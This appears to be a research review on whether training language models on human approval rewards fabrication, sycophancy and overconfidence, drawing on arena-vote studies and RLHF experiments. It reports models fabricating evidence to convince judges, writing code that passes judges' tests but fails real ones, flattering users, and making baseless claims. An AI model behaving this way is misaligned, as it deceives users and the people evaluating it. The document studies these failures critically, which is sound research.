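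The physicians also found almost no made-up facts. They could flag them in any answer but did so only once in 450 ratings. These models may seldom invent facts in short replies to common medical questions, or the physicians, who worked in fields such as dermatology and radiology, may have missed inventions outside their specialties. Either way, there were too few known errors to test whether lay people would have missed them. Afolabi and colleagues describe the two groups as generally aligned.

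Specialists can like the same style of answer as lay people. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both therapists and general users found models' answers clearer, more encouraging and more respectful than those of professionals, but the therapists were reluctant to recommend the models for anything beyond general information. The models' answers may really have been clearer, so the therapists' ratings need not be mistakes. But a developer who asked therapists only which answer they preferred would record their preference for the style without learning of their reservations about using the models.

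Expertise can also matter for qualities that anyone seems able to judge. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares how experts and crowdworkers rated supportive conversations. In 48% of the conversations that experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. A single unusual crowdworker is enough for a conversation to count, so the figure is less dramatic than it sounds, but it still complicates the idea of leaving facts to specialists and tone to everyone else.

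Lay readers are drawn to more than assertive wording. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) reports that they consistently preferred explanations written by models, although these scored lower on criteria that experts use for health communication, including the expression of certainty. The researchers think that clear structure and a neutral tone made the explanations seem complete. If so, training a model to sound less sure would not be enough to stop raters from trusting its errors.

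### Knowledge, effort and time

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain every error that lay raters miss. One of the ten faults in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues was misrepresenting information in the request, for example when the model changed a figure from the article it was meant to summarise. A rater needs no outside knowledge to find this fault, because the correct figure is on the screen. Yet crowdworkers found it in 5.0% of ordinary answers and the researchers in 15.2%. In authoritative answers, the rates were 2.6% and 19.3%.

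The instructions asked the crowdworkers to check facts using Wikipedia or Google. But the job paid 60 pence for a pair of answers, and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour, which implies that they spent less than about three minutes on each pair. Workers had to check both answers for ten kinds of error, so they had around eight seconds for each judgement, which is long enough to recognise a refusal but not to look up an unfamiliar fact.

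Wu and Aji's graduates had little more time, judging ten pairs in about 20 minutes, or two minutes a pair. This may be why they rejected the advice about ten cups of coffee but did little better than the crowdworkers at catching a single invented name. A generally educated person can recognize the bad advice without looking anything up, but has to search to find out whether John Zen exists.

Time alone may not be enough, because people differ in whether they check at all. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) studied people who searched for information with a chatbot and had fact-checking tools available. Some always checked its answers and others never did, and the decision depended on characteristics of the user. A warm tone made people more likely to agree with incorrect answers. People who consulted further AI sources were more accurate, although they may have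 been more careful anyway.

A study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar supports the same conclusion. People trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Both studies tested ordinary users rather than paid raters, who may be more attentive, but they are still relevant to training because many preference votes come from ordinary users.

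Raters' own beliefs can also cause errors. Hosking and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found that optimising models for preferences can sacrifice truthfulness for sycophancy. Sycophancy can't account for much of what the crowdworkers missed in the experiments above, because they judged answers to other people's prompts and hadn't given the model any opinions to agree with.

It is uncertain how much specialist knowledge adds once a rater has enough time and is willing to check. In the two experiments with known or carefully checked errors, the better-performing raters were researchers and graduates who did not specialise in the subjects of the questions. The physicians were closer to being specialists, but they and the lay group rated different things. A direct test would give specialists and lay raters the same answers containing known inventions, ask them the same question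 about accuracy, and set the same time limit for both groups, then repeat the comparison with different limits. Specialists would probably have the largest advantage when time is short, since a pharmacist may recognise an impossible dose at a glance while a lay rater has to look it up. With more time, the lay rater could catch errors about any fact in a reference book, but not errors that only someone trained in the field would know to question.

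## What do users reward in public votes and in products?

Unlike many paid raters, users who vote on a website or press a thumbs-up button have no duty to check facts. They reward accuracy, but mainly by penalizing answers that are badly wrong. They penalize small errors only slightly, and extra length can make up for those errors.

### How an arena ranks models

Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two randomly chosen models. It reveals the models' names only after the vote. Visitors can also reject both answers as bad, and voting is optional.

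Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, but it gives each model one strength instead of scoring each answer. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, A beats B with probability sigmoid(a − b), and a regression finds the strengths that best fit the votes.

A model can climb this ranking by writing longer or more heavily formatted answers. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction called style control, which adds a term for style to the formula:

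P(A wins) = sigmoid(a − b + γ · z)

Here z measures how the two answers differ in style, and γ measures how strongly voters respond to that difference. For length, z depends on the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so 20 extra words matter much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. If two models are equally strong, one writes an answer twice as long as the other's, and γ is 1, then z is 1/3 and the longer answer wins 58% of the time. Without the extra term, those wins would raise the model's estimated strength. The regression can separate the two effects only because the same model's answers vary in length.

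When Li and colleagues controlled for length, headers, bold text and lists, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect of the four. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) later added emoji and tone to the controls. In the results Arena published, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except the mildly negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

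Style control can correct too much. If a long answer is better because it explains its reasoning, the regression will attribute some of its deserved credit to length. Style control also doesn't correct for confabulation, so a made-up answer of ordinary length and format keeps any advantage it had. And because style control adjusts the ranking but not the votes, a developer who trains on the raw votes, as Wen and colleagues did for one of their models, also trains on the preference for length.

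### How much accuracy counts

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated how much voters value accuracy. They used 128,317 English-language comparisons of answers from 105 models, which Arena users made in the summer of 2024 and between April and July 2025. A language model, GLM 5.2, scored every answer for accuracy from 0 to 10. They estimated how an answer's chance of winning depended on this score, on thirteen features such as length, links and tone, and on which model wrote it. Their method allows users to differ in how much they value each of these.

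Accuracy had the largest effect of anything they measured, which counts against the idea that users respond only to style. But most of its value lay at the bottom of the scale. The estimates imply the following win rates for a perfect answer, for a user with average tastes who does not reject both answers:

| Accuracy score of the other answer | Perfect answer wins if both are equally long | Perfect answer wins if the other is one standard deviation longer |
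|---|---|---|
| 9 | 53% | 44% |
| 7 | 57% | 48% |
| 5 | 62% | 53% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 1 | 95% | 92% |

Judging by the spread of lengths in the data, an answer one standard deviation longer is roughly three times as long. The scoring instructions allowed a 6 or 7 for an answer with a minor error or an unsupported claim, so a good answer with one invented name would probably score about 7. If it were three times as long as a perfect answer, it would win slightly more often than not. The crowdworkers and graduates in Wu and Aji's experiment also preferred a long answer with one small invention to a short correct one.

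The study found little evidence that users reward an assertive tone. With accuracy, length and the other features held equal, a tentative answer beat one that was neither tentative nor assertive about 48% of the time, and an assertive answer did so about 49% of the time. The result for tentative answers may not extend to "I don't know", because an abstention is usually much shorter and doesn't give the user an answer.

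Users also seem to differ widely in how much they care about accuracy. In the main version of the analysis, 16% gave it no weight. A version with three groups of users fitted the votes somewhat better. In that version, 35% of users gave accuracy almost no weight, 48% gave it about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% gave it more than five times the average. Using the losses from the main version, a user in the 48% group would choose a perfect answer over one scored 3 only about 56% of the time, while a user in the 17% group would almost always choose the perfect answer.

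The same user could fall into different groups on different votes. Fradkin and colleagues treat every vote as separate, so they cannot tell a user who never cares about accuracy from one who cares but could not judge it that time. For example, someone may spot an error about their home town but miss one about a medieval siege. If users do vary in this way, much of the reward for accuracy comes from a small share of votes, cast by users who happen to know the answer.

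The study's main weakness is that a model, GLM 5.2, rated the accuracy of the answers. It saw only the prompt and the answer, so it presumably relied on what it had learned in training. Claude Opus 4.8 scored a sample of the same answers and put 81% of them in the same band (low, middle or high) as GLM 5.2, but only 46% of those that GLM 5.2 had put in the middle band. Even where the two models agreed, both could have rated the same invented claim as accurate if their training had covered the subject poorly.

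Random errors by the judge would make accuracy look less important to users than it is, while errors that the judge shares with users would make it look more important. If a made-up claim convinces both, the user's vote is counted as a vote for an accurate answer.

Another problem is that the lowest scores, where accuracy mattered most, may combine fabrications with honest abstentions. One user asked when a certain baseball player came up to bat in a YouTube video. The model claimed to have watched the video, which it could not do, and gave a time of 15:48. The judge scored this 0, as instructed for fabrications. But an answer that "fails to address a factual question" was also supposed to get a 0 or 1, and that could describe an honest "I don't know". Some of the heavy penalty for low scores may therefore reflect users' dislike of getting no answer. Measuring how users treat confabulation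 specifically would require scoring abstentions separately from fabrications.

A ranking of models also hides most of the variation in accuracy, because only 9% of the variance in the scores came from differences between models' averages. The rest was among answers from the same model. A developer who wants to use votes to teach a model which of its answers are true needs users to notice differences between individual answers, and a model's rank helps little with that.

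### Citations that users do not check

A citation should make an answer easier to check. Since March 2025, a separate part of Arena has compared models that search the web and cite their sources. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from its first seven weeks, with users in 136 countries. Users tended to vote for answers with more citations.

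To test whether the content of the cited pages mattered, the researchers used a language model to split the answers in about 800 conversations into separate claims and compare each claim with its source. They then added the numbers of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations to the Bradley-Terry regression. Irrelevant citations had almost the same coefficient (0.27) as supporting ones (0.29), while contradicting citations had no clear effect.

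Some of the irrelevant citations accompanied confabulations, in which the claim subtly went beyond the source or the model made up a connection between the two. Users could often have discovered the problem by opening the cited page, but the votes suggest that few did, or that few minded. Similarly, Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 often preferred answers with links that did not work.

The evidence is correlational. An answer with many loosely relevant sources may also cover more ground, and users may have voted for that coverage. A model judged whether each source supported its claim, and it may have labelled some useful citations irrelevant. Miroyan and colleagues found that users were not voting at random. With ties excluded, three expert annotators agreed with the user's choice 68% of the time in a sample of 100 comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

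Another of their experiments suggests that users value more than visible citations. They entered Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in the general arena, where people don't expect models to search, and hid the citations. Overall, users liked the two versions about equally, with 143 votes for the one with search, 156 for the one without and 245 ties. But when the prompt asked for a fact, users preferred the version with search, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. They may have recognised better information, but the researchers attribute the preference to precise figures, dates and names, which an invented answer can also contain.

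Links could become a larger problem if companies tailor answers to each user's votes. Fradkin and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to suit the tastes of simulated users, for instance by including links or keeping answers short. They estimate that the tailored answers would win 68% of the time against ordinary ones, with links accounting for 42% of the gain. But they valued a link the same whether or not it worked. A company that relied on such estimates could reward a model for made-up web addresses.

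### Two releases in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later the company began to withdraw the update, because the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI combined it with other changes, including to how the model used memory and fresh data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, since users sometimes favor agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*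 (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good. It ran an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old, and the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, and some worried about its change of tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this round of hands-on testing. These testers were experienced model designers who knew the company's guidelines for how its models should behave, not specialists in the subjects users ask about. OpenAI weighed their misgivings against the users' approval and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

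The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes were among the things it measured. An answer that earns approval in training by agreeing with the user will usually earn approval in the test for the same reason, and so would a convincing invention. OpenAI regards a thumbs-down as a useful sign of a problem, but users can give one for a false answer only if they notice that it is false.

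OpenAI did not report whether the update made the model confabulate more, so the case is direct evidence only about sycophancy. Even that evidence is weaker because it rests on the company's own early assessment and several things changed at once. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had used its hallucination tests more to track overall progress than to block launches, and it promised that hallucination would become a reason to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good.

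In the same month, Meta drew criticism for entering one version of a model in the arena and releasing another. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), published on 5 April, announced Llama 4 Maverick and gave its arena score as 1417. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, this score put it ahead of GPT-4o and slightly behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The announcement attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", and testers noticed that this was not the model people could download.

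Arena, then called LMArena, published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. It said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". Arena also changed its rules. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental version consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers and often used emoticons. The released version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it.

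The two versions came from the same family, but voters strongly preferred one of them. Style probably explains part of the difference, since the experimental version did worse once Arena controlled for emoji and tone, though Meta may have changed other things too. Nobody has reported whether the version tuned for votes made up more information than the released one, and that comparison would be more useful here than the ranking.

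### Judging answers to one's own question

Miroyan and colleagues think it essential that users judge the answers to their own prompts, because only they know what they wanted. Another rater could easily reward a thorough essay when the user wanted one sentence.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement makes models more sycophantic. Whether it does depends on why raters prefer an answer that agrees with a false belief in the prompt. They may find it more supportive or tactful, even if they don't share the belief, or they may hold the belief themselves. Only the second reason depends on who is rating, because a person who writes a false belief into a prompt usually holds it, while an independent rater may not.

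Suppose people who hold a misconception prefer an answer that agrees with it over a correction 80% of the time, and everyone else does so 30% of the time. If the prompt writers rate the answers and all hold the misconception, the agreeing answer wins 80% of comparisons, and its reward is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, higher than the correction's. If independent raters rate the answers and a fifth of them hold the misconception, the agreeing answer wins only 40% of comparisons, and its reward is about 0.41 lower than the correction's. Training would encourage agreement in the first case and discourage it in the second.

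Shapira and colleagues examined public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For about 30% to 40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user earned a higher average reward than answers that corrected the user. This does not test the conjecture, because they did not compare reward models according to who had rated the training data. The GPT-4o case fits the conjecture, since the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from the people who had written the prompts, but a general liking for supportive answers would explain it equally well. A direct test would give the same prompts and answers to the prompt writers and to independent raters, then compare how often each group preferred the answer that agreed with the user.

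When a model confabulates, the problem is usually that the user has no prior belief about the subject. A user who has never heard of a fourteenth-century siege could recognise their ignorance and decline to choose between two accounts of it. But reading a fluent answer may make people less likely to notice how little they know.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026). Each participant was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could ask a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that the model almost always got wrong.

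In the first experiment, people without access to the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access declined 6%. In a repeat with prepared answers from the same model, the figures were 44% and 3%. The next experiment also asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Without the model, their confidence averaged 29.6 and they got 28% of the answers right, so as a group they judged their own knowledge fairly well. With the model, their confidence averaged 75.9 and they got 10% right. Some of them must have given up correct answers for the model's wrong ones.

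Financial incentives made people with access to the model slightly more cautious. In one experiment, participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, with a reminder beside every question. People with access asked for the model's advice less often than without the incentives, and they declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%. But people without access declined 41%. By these figures, participants with access lost about 6 cents per question on average, and those without lost about half a cent. The results were similar in a further experiment that displayed the model's answer automatically.

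These experiments were an extreme case by design. Following advice is sensible when the advice is usually right, and the researchers did not test whether usually correct advice stops people from saying "I don't know" to the same degree. Three stronger models from 2026, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the film questions correctly, but all three got the hardest one wrong. Participants gave their own answers and did not rate the model's, so the effect on votes is an inference.

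If the effect does carry over, giving raters an "unsure" option, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, may not be enough, because raters who have just read a confident answer might seldom use it. Arena's format offers some protection, because users who see two contradictory answers may realize that at least one is wrong. Users of a chatbot that shows a single answer beside a thumbs-up button get no such warning.

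## Does training on approval make models fabricate more?

Training on approval can make a model's false statements harder to spot and make the model too sure of them. The evidence that it makes them more common is mixed. OpenAI's InstructGPT made things up more often after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning alone, but less often than the original GPT-3. A hallucination rate alone can't settle the question, because a model may make fewer errors but state them more confidently, or make the same number but defend them better.

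### An experiment with readers and programmers

Wen and colleagues tested whether a model trained on approval would learn to mislead its judges without anyone intending it to. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, from the QuALITY benchmark, a model chooses between two answers to a question about a long passage and argues for its choice. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Groups of three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answers, and the wrong option was the incorrect answer they had found most tempting. In the second task, from the APPS benchmark, a model writes a Python program. The program counts as correct only if it passes all the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

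Both models were small, with about seven billion parameters. The researchers first trained Llama 2 to imitate answers and arguments written by people for the reading task, and DeepSeek-Coder to imitate correct programs for the programming task. They then trained these models by reinforcement learning with three different rewards.

The researchers trained one reward model for the reading task on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, and another on people's judgements of 8,525 arguments about the same kind of question, with no time limit on judging. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They based this rule on a pilot study in which people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The rule's results correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between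 one person's verdicts and another's. True correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

The judges were better qualified than typical crowdworkers. For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers on Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They kept 35 after a practice round, dropping people who were often wrong or who agreed blindly with the model. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 students, most of them in computer science or electronic engineering. Readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. No judge knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, or judged the same question twice.

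Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence the amounts were $4 and $2, and answering "unsure" paid $2. For a programmer with a chance p of being right, full confidence paid 1 + 8p dollars on average and 75% confidence paid 2 + 2p, so full confidence paid more whenever p was above 1/6. The programmers had a good reason to look for errors but no financial reason to admit doubt. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

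RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but it changed the judges' verdicts considerably:

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes (reading) | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Judgements of arguments (reading) | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
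| Two easy tests (programming) | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The researchers calculated the false positive rate only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The share of judges who made more errors after the model's training ranged from 71% in one reading experiment to 90% in programming. The programming result is the least certain because it is based on ten people.

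If correctness stays the same, the other two columns show how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. W is the increase in the share of answers that are wrong and approved, and R is the increase in the share that are right and approved. Approval rises by W + R, and the error rate rises by W − R, because approving a right answer removes an error. With the Arena reward, W + R is 9.4 and W − R is 7.4, so W is 8.4 and R is 1.0. Nearly nine tenths of the extra approval went to wrong answers, and in programming practically all of it did. With the reward based on judgements of arguments, W is 10.8 and R is −4.8, so judges approved more wrong answers and fewer right ones.

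The judges put at least as much effort into checking the model's work after it was trained. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these models' errors became harder to spot, but not that they became more common, since the number of wrong answers hardly changed.

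### How the wrong answers became convincing

One question concerned shifting funds towards open access journals, which anyone can read free of charge. Before RLHF, the model wrongly answered that publishers would end up with more money, and supported this with general remarks about costs and subscriptions. After RLHF, it gave the same answer but supported it with what looked like quotations from the passage. One described a 2006 study by John Houghton and Peter Sheehan that calculated open access would add $16 billion a year to the US economy. Another gave a 2008 estimate that it would add $25.8 million a year to Australia's GDP, "or 0.03 percent". The judge was convinced and cited the statistics as a reason.

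Houghton and Sheehan's study exists, so the model may have taken that part from the passage. The Australian figures are inconsistent. If $25.8 million were 0.03% of Australia's GDP, the economy would be worth $86 billion, less than a tenth of its actual size in 2008. An economist might notice this at once, while most readers given three minutes would not. But a reader needs no special knowledge to see that a gain for a national economy doesn't show that publishers would have more money.

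Wen and colleagues report that the model fabricated evidence before and after RLHF. Judges noticed that the evidence fabricated before RLHF was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, and they found the later fabrications more convincing. The researchers did not count the fabrications, so their experiment can't show whether RLHF made the model fabricate more often.

The model also became better at choosing real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, and its arguments became more consistent. Before RLHF, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made the error easy to catch.

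On programming tasks, the trained model wrote more tangled code, with fewer separate functions and more complicated branching. Judges who could not follow the logic had to rely on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote, while the earlier model's program failed the first. On the benchmark's tests, however, the trained model's program passed only 26.8%, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

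The researchers also tried to detect the model's errors from its internal activity. Their detector worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF. Perhaps the RLHF model did not represent its wrong answers as false, which would make them closer to confabulation than deception. Or the detector may have failed to transfer from one model to another.

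### What the judges and the reward model could see

In the experiment, a reward based on careful judgements of the same task did about as much harm as one based on the votes of anonymous users. This is limited evidence that expertise makes little difference, because the judges, though experienced, were not experts on the passage. Readers had three minutes for roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace.

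The task-specific reward was based on human judgements from an earlier study of debate by Khan and colleagues (2024). The judges had unlimited time and tools such as one that marked which quotations were genuine, but they could not see the whole passage. They were therefore lay raters of the story, and their judgements can't show what the model would have learned from raters who knew it. Wen and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not study judges of different abilities.

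The training had a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. The reward models scored each argument without receiving the passage, so they could not check the argument against it. The language model received only the opening of the passage. In a comparison of the shortened and full versions, GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened text.

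Wen and colleagues told their critics that they had limited the information by design, because real judges also lack the time to check long documents. An appendix to their paper lists the training inputs without mentioning the passage, but the main text describes the procedure as standard RLHF. A developer training a model to answer questions about documents would normally let it read them.

Chandna and colleagues re-ran the reading experiment with the Arena-based reward. Under roughly the original conditions, the reward again rose while accuracy slipped. The model also learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, as one might expect if it couldn't tell which answer was right. They then gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy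 rose from 49% to 72%.

With most of the story removed again and the other changes kept, accuracy stayed close to chance. Access to the story therefore explains most of the later gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline also depended on the older model or its instructions.

The re-run did not include human judges, so it did not test whether the remaining errors had become more persuasive. Suppose judges' acceptance of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, the number of wrong answers that judges accepted would still fall, from about 24 in every 100 answers to about 20, even though each error was harder to detect.

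The missing passages make the experiment unlike ordinary commercial training, but arguably closer to the conditions in which models confabulate. A language model that has seen only the opening of a story is much like one asked about a siege it never learned about. A reward model without the story is like a lay rater who cannot look up the siege. Under those conditions, training taught the language model to argue well for its guesses.

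Expert raters would improve the judging without giving the model any new knowledge. Chandna and colleagues gave the story to both the language model and the reward model, so their result can't separate the effect of better judging from that of added knowledge. A useful further test would be to give the full story only to the reward model. If admitting ignorance then scored higher than guessing, better judging might reduce fabrication even without improving accuracy.

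This criticism also applies to the programming result, but less strongly. About 30% of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long, and the model's programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Nobody has re-run the programming experiment without these limits.

Wen and colleagues also trained both models on true correctness, the reward a perfectly informed rater would give. When people judged the results on 160 of the questions, the false positive rate rose much less than under the other rewards. The models also gave more correct answers. In the programming task, judges became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better. In the reading task, the arguments often left judges unsure, partly because the reward depended only on the choice of answer, not on the quality of the argument.

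This makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning misleads people regardless of what it rewards. It also sets a rough upper limit on what expert raters could achieve, since real experts make mistakes and may also favor well-written arguments. The experiment can't show how close experts would come to that limit.

### Invention before and after RLHF

InstructGPT allows a more direct comparison of how often a model makes things up, because OpenAI published results for the model at each stage of training. The figures in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* are:

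| Measure | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up material in closed tasks | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

InstructGPT made things up in closed tasks, such as summaries, about half as often as GPT-3, but the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, which removed most of the fabrication. The rate then more than doubled during RLHF, with the odds of fabrication rising by a factor of about 2.5.

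The contractors' ratings may not have caused all of that increase. Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning of the main InstructGPT models to stop them from getting worse at other tasks. This could have brought back some of GPT-3's behavior. The instruction to put helpfulness above truthfulness may also have contributed, because a summary with an extra detail can seem more helpful than one without it.

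By contrast, RLHF doubled the score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, while supervised fine-tuning slightly lowered it. Many raters could recognise these misconceptions, but they could easily miss an unsupported detail in a summary unless they compared it with the source. We would expect this difference if raters taught the model to avoid the errors they could see, though these figures alone can't establish that explanation.

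Ouyang and colleagues found another sign that RLHF had not removed the ability to abstain. When told to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the models trained with RLHF tended to give a truthful but uninformative answer rather than a confident falsehood, and GPT-3 did this less well. Truthfulness did not improve at every model size, since the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

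*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) found a decline in other small models. Training open models of up to about seven billion parameters on Anthropic's public preference data lowered their truthfulness on TruthfulQA by about 25% on average. Opposite results on the same benchmark, from different models and raters, are evidence against any general rule that human feedback makes models more truthful or less. Differences in model size, training method and instructions to raters could all contribute, so the contrast doesn't show that OpenAI's contractors were better judges than Anthropic's crowdworkers.

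### Confidence before and after RLHF

A model's confidence can become less reliable even as it gives more correct answers. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compares the probabilities the model assigned to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right. The average gap between the two was 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 afterwards, yet post-training greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA.

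Optimising for reward can produce this loss of calibration even if raters don't prefer confident answers. Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 60%, and such answers are right 60% of the time. If the reward model scores that answer one point above the only alternative, full optimisation at β = 3 raises its probability to about 97%, although it is still right only 60% of the time. This can happen because reinforcement learning rewards the model for choosing whatever scores best, rather than for matching how often things occur in text, as pretraining does. The model's probabilities therefore no longer have to match its chances of being right.

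Users normally see words, not these probabilities. A model could say "I'm fairly sure" in the right places even if its internal probabilities were badly calibrated. But Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models tended to score answers higher when they stated high confidence, whether or not the answers were good. Training on such a reward can push a model to claim more certainty without changing the facts it states.

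In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem, indifference to truth. They compared a model's claims with the beliefs suggested by its internal probabilities, and found that the two matched less closely after RLHF. In one test, a shopping assistant had no information about whether a product had a feature the customer wanted. It claimed that the product had the feature about a fifth of the time before RLHF and more than four fifths of the time afterwards.

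Of the results here, this one comes closest to showing that training on approval makes confabulation more common, because the assistant made baseless claims far more often after this training. However, the result comes from a sales setting, where a positive reply pleases the customer at once and the disappointment comes later. Someone who asks for the date of a battle has less reason to prefer one answer over another, so the effect may be smaller for ordinary factual questions.

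### When the reward favours a false belief

Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured answers that agreed with a user's false belief on about 30% to 40% of the prompts tested. In one prompt, the user asked whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and added, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that supported the false belief and 64 that corrected it. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

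The supporting answers had the higher average reward on a slightly larger share of prompts when the user challenged a correct answer by asking "Are you sure?" So the reward favoured the correction on most prompts. Training would still push the model the wrong way on many prompts, but this does not show that human feedback generally rewards agreement with falsehoods.

The researchers next tested whether the sign of the reward gap predicted the effect of optimisation, as the covariance theorem implies. They applied best-of-N selection to a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the false belief more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap.

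This result was partly inevitable, because a system that picks high-scoring answers will pick more of whatever scores highly. The test was still worthwhile because the researchers had measured the gap on answers from a different language model and had used average scores, whereas selection depends on the highest ones. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the version before it, even though most prompts had a negative gap. A few very high-scoring answers could explain this, or the prompts with a positive gap may have shifted more than the others.

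The measured gaps may partly reflect style, since the supporting and correcting answers came from different instructions and could differ in tone as well as truth. The reward models were also small, with at most seven billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones. This work includes no comparable measurement for invented answers to neutral questions. Such a measurement would require many invented answers and many abstentions for the same prompt, written in a similar style, and would show whether the reward gap for confabulation is positive.

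### Biases that the reward model adds

A reward model may score answers higher for a feature that its raters did not favour. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o write 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. They then compared people's choices with those of four public reward models.

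For length, jargon, formatting and flattery, three experienced online workers recruited through Prolific judged each pair, and the majority decided. The questions for vagueness concerned research on language technology, so three of the researchers acted as expert judges.

The reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They did not prefer jargon on average, but they chose jargon-heavy answers 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They chose lists 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. They chose flattering answers slightly less often than people, who did so about 50% of the time. Chatbots asked to judge the same answers chose the flattering ones about 75% to 85% of the time.

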